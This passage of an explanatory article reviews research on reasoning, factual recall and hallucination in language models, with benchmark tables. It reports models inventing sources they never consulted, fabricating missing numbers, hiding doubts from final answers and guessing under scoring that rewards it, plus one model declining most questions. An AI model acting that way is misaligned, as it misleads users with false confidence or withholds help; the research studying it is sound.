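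Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model must continue the start of the Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, which stops just before the answer. The other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. Reasoning is always off for these two, because the model could otherwise work out a fact that it hadn't stored.

Four more questions test whether the model can recall the fact without the article. Two follow the article's order ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), and two reverse it ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

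If $c_q$ of the eight answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade for the question is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

which leaves out refusals and partly correct answers. A model encodes a fact if the grade is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if the grade is above 0.5 for all four of the forward and reverse questions. Every fact then falls into one of five profiles, which look like this for the Oasis fact:

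- Encoding failure: the model can't complete the article and can't answer all four questions, even with reasoning.
- Recall failure: it completes the article with "Boardwalk" but gets at least one of the four questions wrong, with or without reasoning.
- Direct recall: it completes the article and answers all four questions without reasoning.
- Recall with reasoning: it completes the article but needs reasoning to answer all four.
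- Inference without encoding: it can't complete the article, but with reasoning it works out that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk put on new Manchester bands in the 1990s, and that this is probably the answer.

The table breaks down the facts for five of the models. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3 are not reasoning models, so for them "reasoning" means a step-by-step prompt.

| Share of facts (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
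|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts despite having encoded them. Reasoning cut these recall failures to 11% and 12%. Increasing a model's size mainly helps it encode more facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

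The gap between encoding and knowing results partly from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but four out of four to know it. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, which is not far from the actual figures. Results on a single fact are surely not independent, though, and even on the forward questions, which are easier, GPT-5 passed both for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. The effect of reasoning doesn't depend on this difference in definitions, because the same four questions measure knowledge in both modes.

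### What reasoning recovers

In the seven reasoning models, reasoning recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. For the strongest models, the second figure is based on very few facts, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40. GPT-5 mini gives a better comparison because it failed to encode more than 350. Reasoning recovered about 19% of those and 52% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know directly.

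Zhao and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, but their theorem can't be used to estimate how often a direct answer misses a stored fact. By Calderon and colleagues' strict measure, this happens for a quarter to a third of Wikipedia facts in the best models they tested, and reasoning fixes about half or more of these cases.

Reasoning improved recall more for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all of both (94.5% and 99.5%). Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. The gain was larger for rare facts because the model had failed to recall more of them, but reasoning recovered a smaller share of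 those failures (55%, compared with 73% for popular facts).

GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded. Reasoning also helped more with these than with forward questions, adding 19 points compared with 12, which left the two directions only 2 points apart. So the reversal curse, which was nearly absolute in models fine-tuned on invented facts, is much milder for a large model with real facts, and reasoning removes most of what is left. None of 104 statistical tests found a significant difference between everyday questions and ones worded close to the article.

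Without reasoning, the models answered reverse multiple-choice questions no less accurately than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have stored the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. Another possible explanation is that multiple choice lets the model answer using only the direction it learned. When the question lists Oasis among four bands, the model can go from each band to its first venue and pick the band whose venue matches the club.

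### More variety or better recall

Reasoning might raise scores simply by making answers more varied. Suppose a model gives the same wrong venue for Oasis in all eight answers. If reasoning makes its answers vary more, two of the eight might name the correct venue, the Boardwalk, by luck. The model would then sometimes give the right answer, but not reliably.

To check for this, Calderon and colleagues looked at how consistently the models were right. For each question they took the number of correct answers $k$ out of $n = 8$ and estimated the chance that a repeat of the experiment would give at least $m$ correct answers:

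$$\hat P(K \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{j} \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-j}$$

They then counted the questions for which this chance is above one half. With $m = 1$, the count shows how often the model can find the right answer at all, and with $m = 7$, how often it is right nearly every time. Extra variety can raise the first count but not the second.

In the reasoning models that Calderon and colleagues examined, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised the count at every value of $m$, so variety can't be the whole explanation. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, a step-by-step prompt increased the number of questions with at least one right answer but reduced the number with nearly all answers right. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both. Based on the figures in the table, a prompt recovered 34% of encoded but unknown facts for GPT-4.1 and 21% for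 the largest Gemma 3 model, compared with 40% to 65% for the reasoning models. The ability to recall facts by reasoning may therefore come from training, although the researchers point out that these model families also differ in size and data.

Consistency doesn't show whether a model recalled the fact or inferred it from others. Calderon and colleagues favour recall, because reasoning helped far more with encoded facts and because each question needs only one stored fact. They acknowledge that the first reason isn't decisive. A model that hasn't stored where Oasis first played has probably stored less about the band, so it also has less to infer from. In a separate 2026 study, Gekhman and colleagues attribute similar gains to the extra computation and to related facts that the model writes before answering.

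The definition of encoding is another weak point because it is based entirely on behaviour, as it has to be when researchers can't see a model's weights. A model may guess a fact it never stored from the hundred words of context, or fail to complete an article whose facts it has stored. The selection process was designed to exclude guessable answers, and the main results held when Calderon and colleagues changed the threshold of 0.5, even to 0.99. But all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in full in their training data. We should expect many more encoding failures on facts from local newspapers or company records, where reasoning would have less to recover.

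### Right answers that reasoning spoils

The five profiles can't show any harm from reasoning, because a fact counts as direct recall if the model knows it without reasoning, even if the model gets it wrong with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues note that this happened with some facts, so adding up the three successful profiles slightly overstates how well the models do with reasoning on.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with reasoning on and off. They compared the two answers to each question to count how many correct answers were lost by switching modes.

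| TriviaQA (% of questions) | Right without reasoning | Fixed by reasoning | Spoiled by reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 65.1 |

Reasoning raised accuracy at every model size, but by only 4 to 7 points, because it made about one right answer wrong for every two wrong answers it corrected. As model size increased, the share of right answers that reasoning made wrong fell from 22% for the smallest model to 10% for the largest, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 16% to 26%.

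The balance between answers corrected and answers made wrong was worse on an open version of Natural Questions, where reasoning corrected 9.4% of the 8B model's answers and made 8.1% wrong. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, reasoning corrected 4.1% of the smallest model's answers and made the same share wrong, while for the largest model it corrected 7.1% and made 4.4% wrong. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, it made less than 2% of answers wrong at every model size.

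When asked which country administers Christmas Island, for example, the model correctly answers Australia without reasoning, but with reasoning it confuses the island with British territories and answers the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that when the model was right without reasoning but wrong with it, the reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused". They conclude that when a model is unsure of a fact, further reasoning produces no new evidence and may increase the uncertainty. That seems plausible, but models also write such phrases before giving correct answers, so the phrases don't show that the reasoning caused the error.

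The count may overstate the harm because Wang and colleagues picked tokens partly at random in both modes. On questions that a model gets right half the time with or without reasoning, chance alone will make reasoning appear to fix a quarter of the answers and spoil another quarter. Two direct answers to the same question would also differ sometimes. Chance can't explain all the differences, though. When Wang and colleagues sampled six answers per mode to choose training questions, about 7% of the TriviaQA questions they tried showed a very large difference between the modes for the 4B model, in one direction or the other.

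Wang and colleagues also count declining to answer as wrong. If a model correctly says "Australia" without reasoning but "I'm not sure" with it, they count the answer as spoiled by reasoning and call it a hallucination. Anyone who minds false answers more than missing ones therefore can't tell from these figures whether reasoning did more good than harm.

A system that always picked the better mode for each question would score much higher than either mode alone. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, it would score 63.9%, compared with 56.4% for always reasoning. However, when Wang and colleagues trained a separate program to decide from the question alone whether to reason, the score was 54.9%, lower than for always reasoning.

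Their remedy is to change the reasoning itself through reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes six answers with reasoning and two without. Each answer earns a point if it is right and loses one if it isn't, and training makes answers more likely if they score above the group's average. If $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ are the average scores with and without reasoning, and $\alpha$ is the share of answers with reasoning (here 0.75), a reasoned answer with score $R$ is judged by

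$$R - \big(\alpha\mu_T + (1-\alpha)\mu_N\big) = (R - \mu_T) + (1-\alpha)(\mu_T - \mu_N)$$

When direct answers do better, the last term is negative and training discourages the reasoning on that question. This would not happen if the group contained only reasoned answers. Averaged over six factual tests, accuracy with reasoning rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4B model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8B model. Training on reasoned answers alone gave 23.3% and 27.9%. The method worked only with questions chosen because the two modes differed sharply on them. It also deducts a point for "I don't know", the same as for a false answer, so it does not favor abstaining over guessing.

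### When the prompt contains the facts

Reasoning can also introduce false statements in tasks that don't require a model to recall facts. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, placed models in small simulated worlds where a program tracks the true state. The simplest world is a grid of rooms with objects, doors, fire and water. The model reads a description of the world and answers questions. "Perceptual" questions are about something in the description, and "causal" questions are about what will happen next, for example which tiles will still be passable as a room floods.

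| False answers in the grid worlds (%) | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Memory of earlier observations | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Causal | 19.7 | 24.0 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| All questions | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

With reasoning on, both Claude models made fewer errors in reading the description but more in predicting what would follow from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting requires the model to work out intermediate states, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to make one up.

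Their chess results don't fit this explanation well. Predicting the position after one or two moves also requires imagining intermediate states, yet reasoning lowered GPT-5.5's error rate on such questions from 43% to 1%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's from 52% to 13%. The two Claude models improved by only 2 and 5 points. The cause may be something more specific to the grid worlds, such as the notice boards in some levels, which display rules or claims about the world. On one causal level, Opus 4.6's error rate was 42.0% with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without one.

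Reasoning also helped when models answered questions about long records of commands typed into a computer. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 79.2% with reasoning off to 86.2% at the highest setting, and GPT-5.5's rose from 86.4% to 94.9%. But GPT-5.5 did worse at three of the four reasoning settings than with no reasoning on questions that couldn't be answered from the record, where the right response was that it couldn't tell.

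Even if the rise in causal errors is real, it is weak evidence about closed-book questions. The description contains everything the model needs, so these errors are mistakes in inference rather than recall. They do show that reasoning can improve a model's answers to one kind of question and worsen its answers to another.

### When "off" doesn't mean off

A model with its reasoning switched off may still write out its reasoning in the answer, although all these comparisons assume that it answers directly. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models did this, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. They separated each final answer from the text before it. GPT-5.5 then judged whether that text contained a step of reasoning, such as a calculation or a comparison, and not just a lead-in or a restatement of the question. Five people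 who labelled a sample agreed with its judgements 98.8% of the time on average.

| Responses with visible reasoning (%) | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, prompt asks for the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended maths | 99.7 | 62.0 |

On maths problems, switching off reasoning changed where the models wrote their reasoning but had almost no effect on whether they reasoned. Asking for only the answer was more effective at preventing reasoning, but it lowered accuracy on these problems by about 15 points on average in the five models whose reasoning can be turned off completely. Accuracy on yes/no questions barely changed.

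None of the open-ended questions tests recall of a stored fact, so the 99.7% figure doesn't apply to questions such as who won an award, where there is little to work out. The multiple-choice humanities questions are closer to tests of recall, and results on those varied widely between models. With reasoning off, visible reasoning appeared in 4% of responses from the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, 57% from the 4-billion-weight one and 83% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

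Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, call the same problem "reasoning leakage". With reasoning off, Qwen3 4B averaged 2,679 tokens per response to graduate-level science questions, while an older Qwen model with no reasoning mode averaged 775. They attribute this to the two modes sharing the same weights. When they gave each mode its own copy of part of the network, responses with reasoning off were much shorter than after ordinary training on the same kind of data.

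This leakage will usually make reasoning look less important than it is. If the model already reasons a little when it is supposed to answer directly, comparing the two modes will undercount both the answers that reasoning fixes and those it spoils. The effect should be strongest in maths. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model got 92% of GSM8K problems right with reasoning off, whereas Llama 3.1 70B got only 39% right in Sprague and colleagues' tests, where it did answer immediately. The Qwen model is newer, but it very probably wrote out its working even with reasoning off. The gap between reasoning's effect on maths and its effect on facts is therefore likely to be larger than on/off comparisons suggest.

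A tight limit on answer length can instead make reasoning look more useful than it is. Liu and colleagues generally allowed 256 tokens for an answer and another 16,000 for reasoning when it was on. With reasoning off, a model that starts to work through a chess position in its answer could run out of space before it reaches a conclusion.

In both modes, Calderon and colleagues asked for only a short answer, which should have removed most of the visible reasoning from the direct answers. Hidden reasoning is harder to exclude. They report setting the reasoning effort or budget to zero, but Lei and colleagues list "minimal" as the lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash, which both studies tested. If some hidden reasoning remained, the model's recall without reasoning is below its direct-answer score of 73%, and reasoning accounts for more of what it can recall.

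## Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

Most reasoning models can reason for a shorter or longer time, and longer reasoning usually gives better answers in maths and programming. Zhao and colleagues, who proved that extra computation can't add facts to a model's weights, also tested its effect on closed-book questions. Longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy, but it changed how often the models answered.

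### Three ways to make a model reason for longer

They tested 14 models on SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, a set of 824 multi-hop questions. One FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The way they lengthened the reasoning depended on the model:

- Effort setting: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b (a small OpenAI model with public weights) ran at low, medium and high effort, and xAI's Grok-3 mini at low and high.
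- Token budget: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had between 256 and 2,048 tokens for reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had between 1,024 and 4,096.
- Appending "Wait": whenever one of three distilled DeepSeek models or two Qwen3 models tried to stop reasoning, the program added the word "Wait" and the model carried on. It did this up to 12 times per question.

Appending "Wait" pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped, so it is a less natural test than the other two.

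Most of the models were instructed to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions with this instruction, so they got prompts that didn't mention declining. Claude's prompt also instructed it to use up its whole token budget. These two models' willingness to answer is therefore not comparable with that of the others.

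For most models, accuracy hardly changed with longer reasoning. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more between medium and high. Both Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but doubling it to 2,048 brought no further gain.

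The wrong-answer rate changed much more. From the shortest to the longest reasoning on SimpleQA, it rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, over 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for the 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek derived from Qwen. The DeepSeek model still made more errors than comparable open models.

### Attempts and errors

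A model can give more wrong answers because it attempts more questions or because it gets more of its attempts wrong. If $a$ is the share of questions it attempts, $e$ the error rate among those attempts and $c$ its accuracy over all questions, the wrong-answer rate is

$$w = a \times e = a - c$$

The second form holds because every attempt is either right or wrong. If accuracy is stuck, each extra attempt adds exactly one wrong answer.

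At low effort, GPT-5 mini got 22.1% of SimpleQA questions right and 40.6% wrong, so it attempted 62.7% of them and was wrong on 65% of those it attempted. If at high effort it got the same share of all questions right but 15 points more wrong, it must have attempted about 78% and been wrong on 72% of those.

To see where the new errors came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same question at two levels of reasoning. gpt-oss-20b got some SimpleQA questions wrong at high effort but not at low. At low effort, it had declined to answer 95.0% of these and answered 5.0% correctly. On the other two sets, it had declined over 85% of such questions. Longer reasoning therefore rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. That may be partly because gpt-oss-20b had few right answers to begin with. For comparison, Qwen3 14B, a somewhat smaller model, got only 3.4% of SimpleQA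 right.

The models that made fewer errors with longer reasoning did so mostly by declining to answer. This accounted for 93.1% of the errors Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA by reasoning for longer, and 88.8% for the distilled DeepSeek model. Neither model recalled much more. Longer reasoning made these two models less willing to answer but made the OpenAI models more willing, so length alone can't determine the effect. Differences in training are a likely cause, but Zhao and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

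GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at around 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold, even though its wrong answers rose by 9 points. At that F-score, extra guesses leave the score unchanged if about 26% of them are right, so the extra wrong answers must have come with roughly 3 points of extra right ones. That makes the longer reasoning worse for nearly everyone except people who would accept three wrong answers to get one more right one.

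### A little reasoning compared with none

Zhao and colleagues point out that some reasoning can still be better than none, so these results don't mean that models should answer factual questions immediately. They ran six of the models with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The table compares these runs with ones that used a small amount of reasoning, which averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens on SimpleQA. The shares attempted and the error rates are calculated from their figures.

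| SimpleQA (%), without → with a little reasoning | Right | Attempted | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 44.6 → 56.3 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 97.4 → 62.7 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 41.7 → 70.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 60.5 → 72.2 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 80.9 → 33.3 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 52.6 → 36.5 | 92 → 91 |

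With reasoning, GPT-5 doubled its accuracy and halved its error rate on the questions it attempted, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers stored facts. The Qwen3 models had almost no stored facts to recover, and reasoning helped them only by making them decline more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions at nearly the same error rate, so the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers both rose by well over half.

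The gains were larger on FRAMES, as we would expect for questions that need several facts. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Part of that gain also came from a greater willingness to answer, because with minimal reasoning the model had declined 75% of the questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case where reasoning for longer, not just reasoning at all, made answers more factual. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, the summary of the model's reasoning ends at her new birth year, 1958, and the model answers Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, the summary continues to 1968, the year she would have turned ten, and lists the Prime Ministers of the 1960s, and the model correctly answers Harold Wilson. When the larger budget removed an error on FRAMES, the new response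 was right 71.5% of the time. The extra tokens let the model finish a chain of steps, which most SimpleQA questions don't require.

### How "maybe in 2005" became the answer

One SimpleQA question asks in what year John Mylopoulos, a professor at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 in a few lines, wrote that it was uncertain and declined. At high effort, its reasoning ran to several hundred words:

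1. It suggested 2008 and 2004, and stated that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001.
2. After some general remarks about his work, it wrote that AAAI had recognised him "maybe in 2005".
3. It claimed to remember a sentence announcing this, and then imagined a CV that "maybe lists" the fellowship under 2005.
4. It wrote that it was still not entirely sure, and decided to "cross-check with other sources".
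5. The source was its own supposed memory of a list on AAAI's website, after which it wrote "So I think it's safe."
6. It declared itself "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

The right answer is 1993. The model had ruled it out near the start because of the false claim about 2001, so later checks could not have helped. In each check, the model restated the year it had already proposed and treated the new sentence as support.

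Zhao and colleagues describe this as a sign of confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A second trace supports them better, because in it the model rejected a correction it had written itself. gpt-oss-20b had to name the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. It assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024 and settled on a game from 2014. Late in its reasoning, it wrote that *Borderlands 2* came out in 2012, ten years before a 2022 release. The game and dates were right, but the model dismissed them with the nonsensical remark that 2022 "is not 10 years prior" and kept its wrong answer.

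Two traces can't show how common this is, so Zhao and colleagues also measured where the wrong final answer first appears in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appeared on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. It also came up more often afterwards at high effort. They conclude that longer reasoning introduces wrong answers earlier and then reinforces them.

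The word "earlier" is misleading, though, because the model's reasoning on SimpleQA grew more than eightfold, and 17.2% of a text eight times as long is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of the short one. If the wrong answers had typical lengths, the model reached them later at high effort and then wrote far more text after them. That extra text could be reinforcement or checking that failed. The measurement covers only wrong answers, so we can't tell whether right answers recur in the same way, though they probably do when a model double-checks something it knows. The traces make confirmation bias plausible, but showing that repeating a guess causes the model to commit to it would require changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

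Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar error when asked how much bond Jeffrey Epstein posted in July 2006. With a limit of 256 tokens, it planned how to look for the figure, reached the limit and declined to answer. With 512, it wrote that CNN and the *New York Times* agreed on $2 million, though it had no access to either. The reference answer is $3,000.

Longer reasoning helps much more when the model can check its answer against sources it didn't write. In Zhao and colleagues' test on hard research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, more reasoning made GPT-5 mini more accurate only when it had a search tool. With the tool, its wrong-answer rate also fell, from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, the model wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and its wrong-answer rate rose by over 10 percentage points.

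### Questions with no right answer

When a model declines a SimpleQA question, it might have been able to answer correctly. Unanswerable questions avoid this problem, because declining is always right. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer (which country will host the 2050 Olympics?), some rest on a false premise, and others leave out something essential. For example, a dog owner with a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They made unanswerable maths problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

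The comparison covers two reasoning models and the ordinary models they were trained from. It measures the share of unanswerable questions on which each model declined to answer, asked for more information or pointed out the problem.

| Averages in AbstentionBench (%) | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81 | 46 |
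| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (trained from Qwen 2.5) | 80 | 43 |

The average loss, given as 24% in the paper's abstract, was 24 percentage points. It occurred even in maths and science, where the reasoning models should be strongest. When a maths problem was missing its numbers, the models often made some up and solved the resulting problem. Doubts frequently appeared in their reasoning but were left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so.

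Part of the loss may come from the experiment's design. The program stopped s1.1's reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and added the words "Final Answer:", which may have discouraged the model from abstaining. The comparison also mixes the effect of writing out reasoning with the effect of the training. OpenAI's o1, which ran without the cutoff or the added words, abstained on 66% of the questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

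Kirichenko and colleagues then cut off s1.1's reasoning at points between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on answerable problems, while abstention on unanswerable ones stayed level on one set and got worse on another. o1 didn't follow this pattern. On science questions with missing context, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and on two maths sets the effort setting made little difference. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that shorter reasoning may help when a task leaves out information.

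### Things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They made these by splicing together parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appear in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked the models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Any response that supplies information instead of abstaining counts as a hallucination.

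| Hallucinations about invented terms (%) | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |

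The two reasoning models were good at recognising that a term doesn't exist when asked directly whether it did. But when asked about the term as if it existed, they invented a meaning, a date or a place much more often than most of the ordinary models. Having the model first check that the term exists might therefore help, as separate checking questions helped Llama correct its lists of politicians.

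This is weaker evidence about reasoning than AbstentionBench's, because Jung and Gonen did not compare the reasoning models with versions of the same models without reasoning. Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, did worst. The ordinary models that did best also declined more questions about real things, so some of their success comes from general caution.

In Jung and Gonen's tests, gpt-oss-20b made things up less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on all four kinds of question, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' tests its errors rose with effort. Jung and Gonen suggest that the extra tokens may help the model recall what it knows. But they counted only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium and high effort the model often hit the token limit before finishing. If this happened most often on the terms it would have made something up about, excluding those responses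 would lower the measured rate of invention. We can therefore conclude that more reasoning doesn't steadily increase invention, but not that it prevents it.

### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in two parts why a model answers when it doesn't know. They start with a model that has only learned to predict text. To produce true statements, it must in effect be able to tell them from false ones, and they prove that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting true statements from random false ones. For facts without any pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, the model can't do this sorting unless the fact was in its training data. They expect that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in that data, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

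Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. They imagine a Model A that always indicates when it is unsure and a Model B that is identical except that it guesses. Model B scores higher, so a developer who picks models by score will pick it. They compare this to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing.

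"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of a model guessing when it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

This can explain why models guess, but not by itself why they guess more after reasoning for longer. Training for right answers may teach a model to use its reasoning to find an answer it can submit, so longer reasoning more often produces one. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect something similar and looked at Tülu, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, but only from 53% to 51% for the small model and from 67% to 66% for the large one. That stage alone was evidently not enough to cause the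 drops of 20 points or more in the dedicated reasoning models.

Prompt wording can matter more than the amount of reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to answer only when sure, Qwen3 8B's wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA rose from 30% to over 90%, a bigger change than any they got by lengthening the reasoning. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question) describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless refusals. But the same wording doesn't suit every model. When told to answer only when sure, GPT-5 mini declined more than 80% of questions.

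Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising "I don't know", because a few special tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the others that reward guessing. Zhao and colleagues ask researchers to report right, wrong and declined answers together. Accuracy alone would show that GPT-5 does slightly better at high effort than at low effort, but not that it also gave false answers to another 9% of the questions.

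## Experiments that edit the written reasoning

Switching reasoning on or raising the effort level gives a model both more computation before it answers and more text to read back. To separate these effects, researchers keep the question $q$, edit the model's original reasoning $c$ into a new version $c'$, and have the model answer again. They then compare answers drawn from $p(a \mid q, c)$ with answers drawn from $p(a \mid q, c')$. The weights and the question stay the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the edit.

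The simplest edits are cutting the reasoning short and adding a mistake to it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part that changed. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length tests whether the extra computation alone helps.

### Cutting and corrupting a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made all of these edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-weight model, trained to act as an assistant, write 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The chains averaged four sentences. In one test, the model had to answer with none of the chain, then with only its first sentence, then with its first two, and so on. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued the chain from there.

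For example, in one algebra question, 30% of a fictional population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The task is to find what percentage of the whole population owns at least four. The model's own chain multiplies the two figures and correctly gets 7.2%. The corrupted chain has 20% in place of 24%. Continuing from it, the model calculates 6%, finds that this isn't one of the options and picks 4.67%, even though the question still contains the correct figure of 24%.

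The table shows six of the tests. The first two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all possible positions of the cut or mistake.

| Lanham and colleagues (%) | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (many exam subjects) | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
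| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 11 | 20 | 59 | 63 |
| ARC, hard set (school science) | 5 | 11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC, easy set | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

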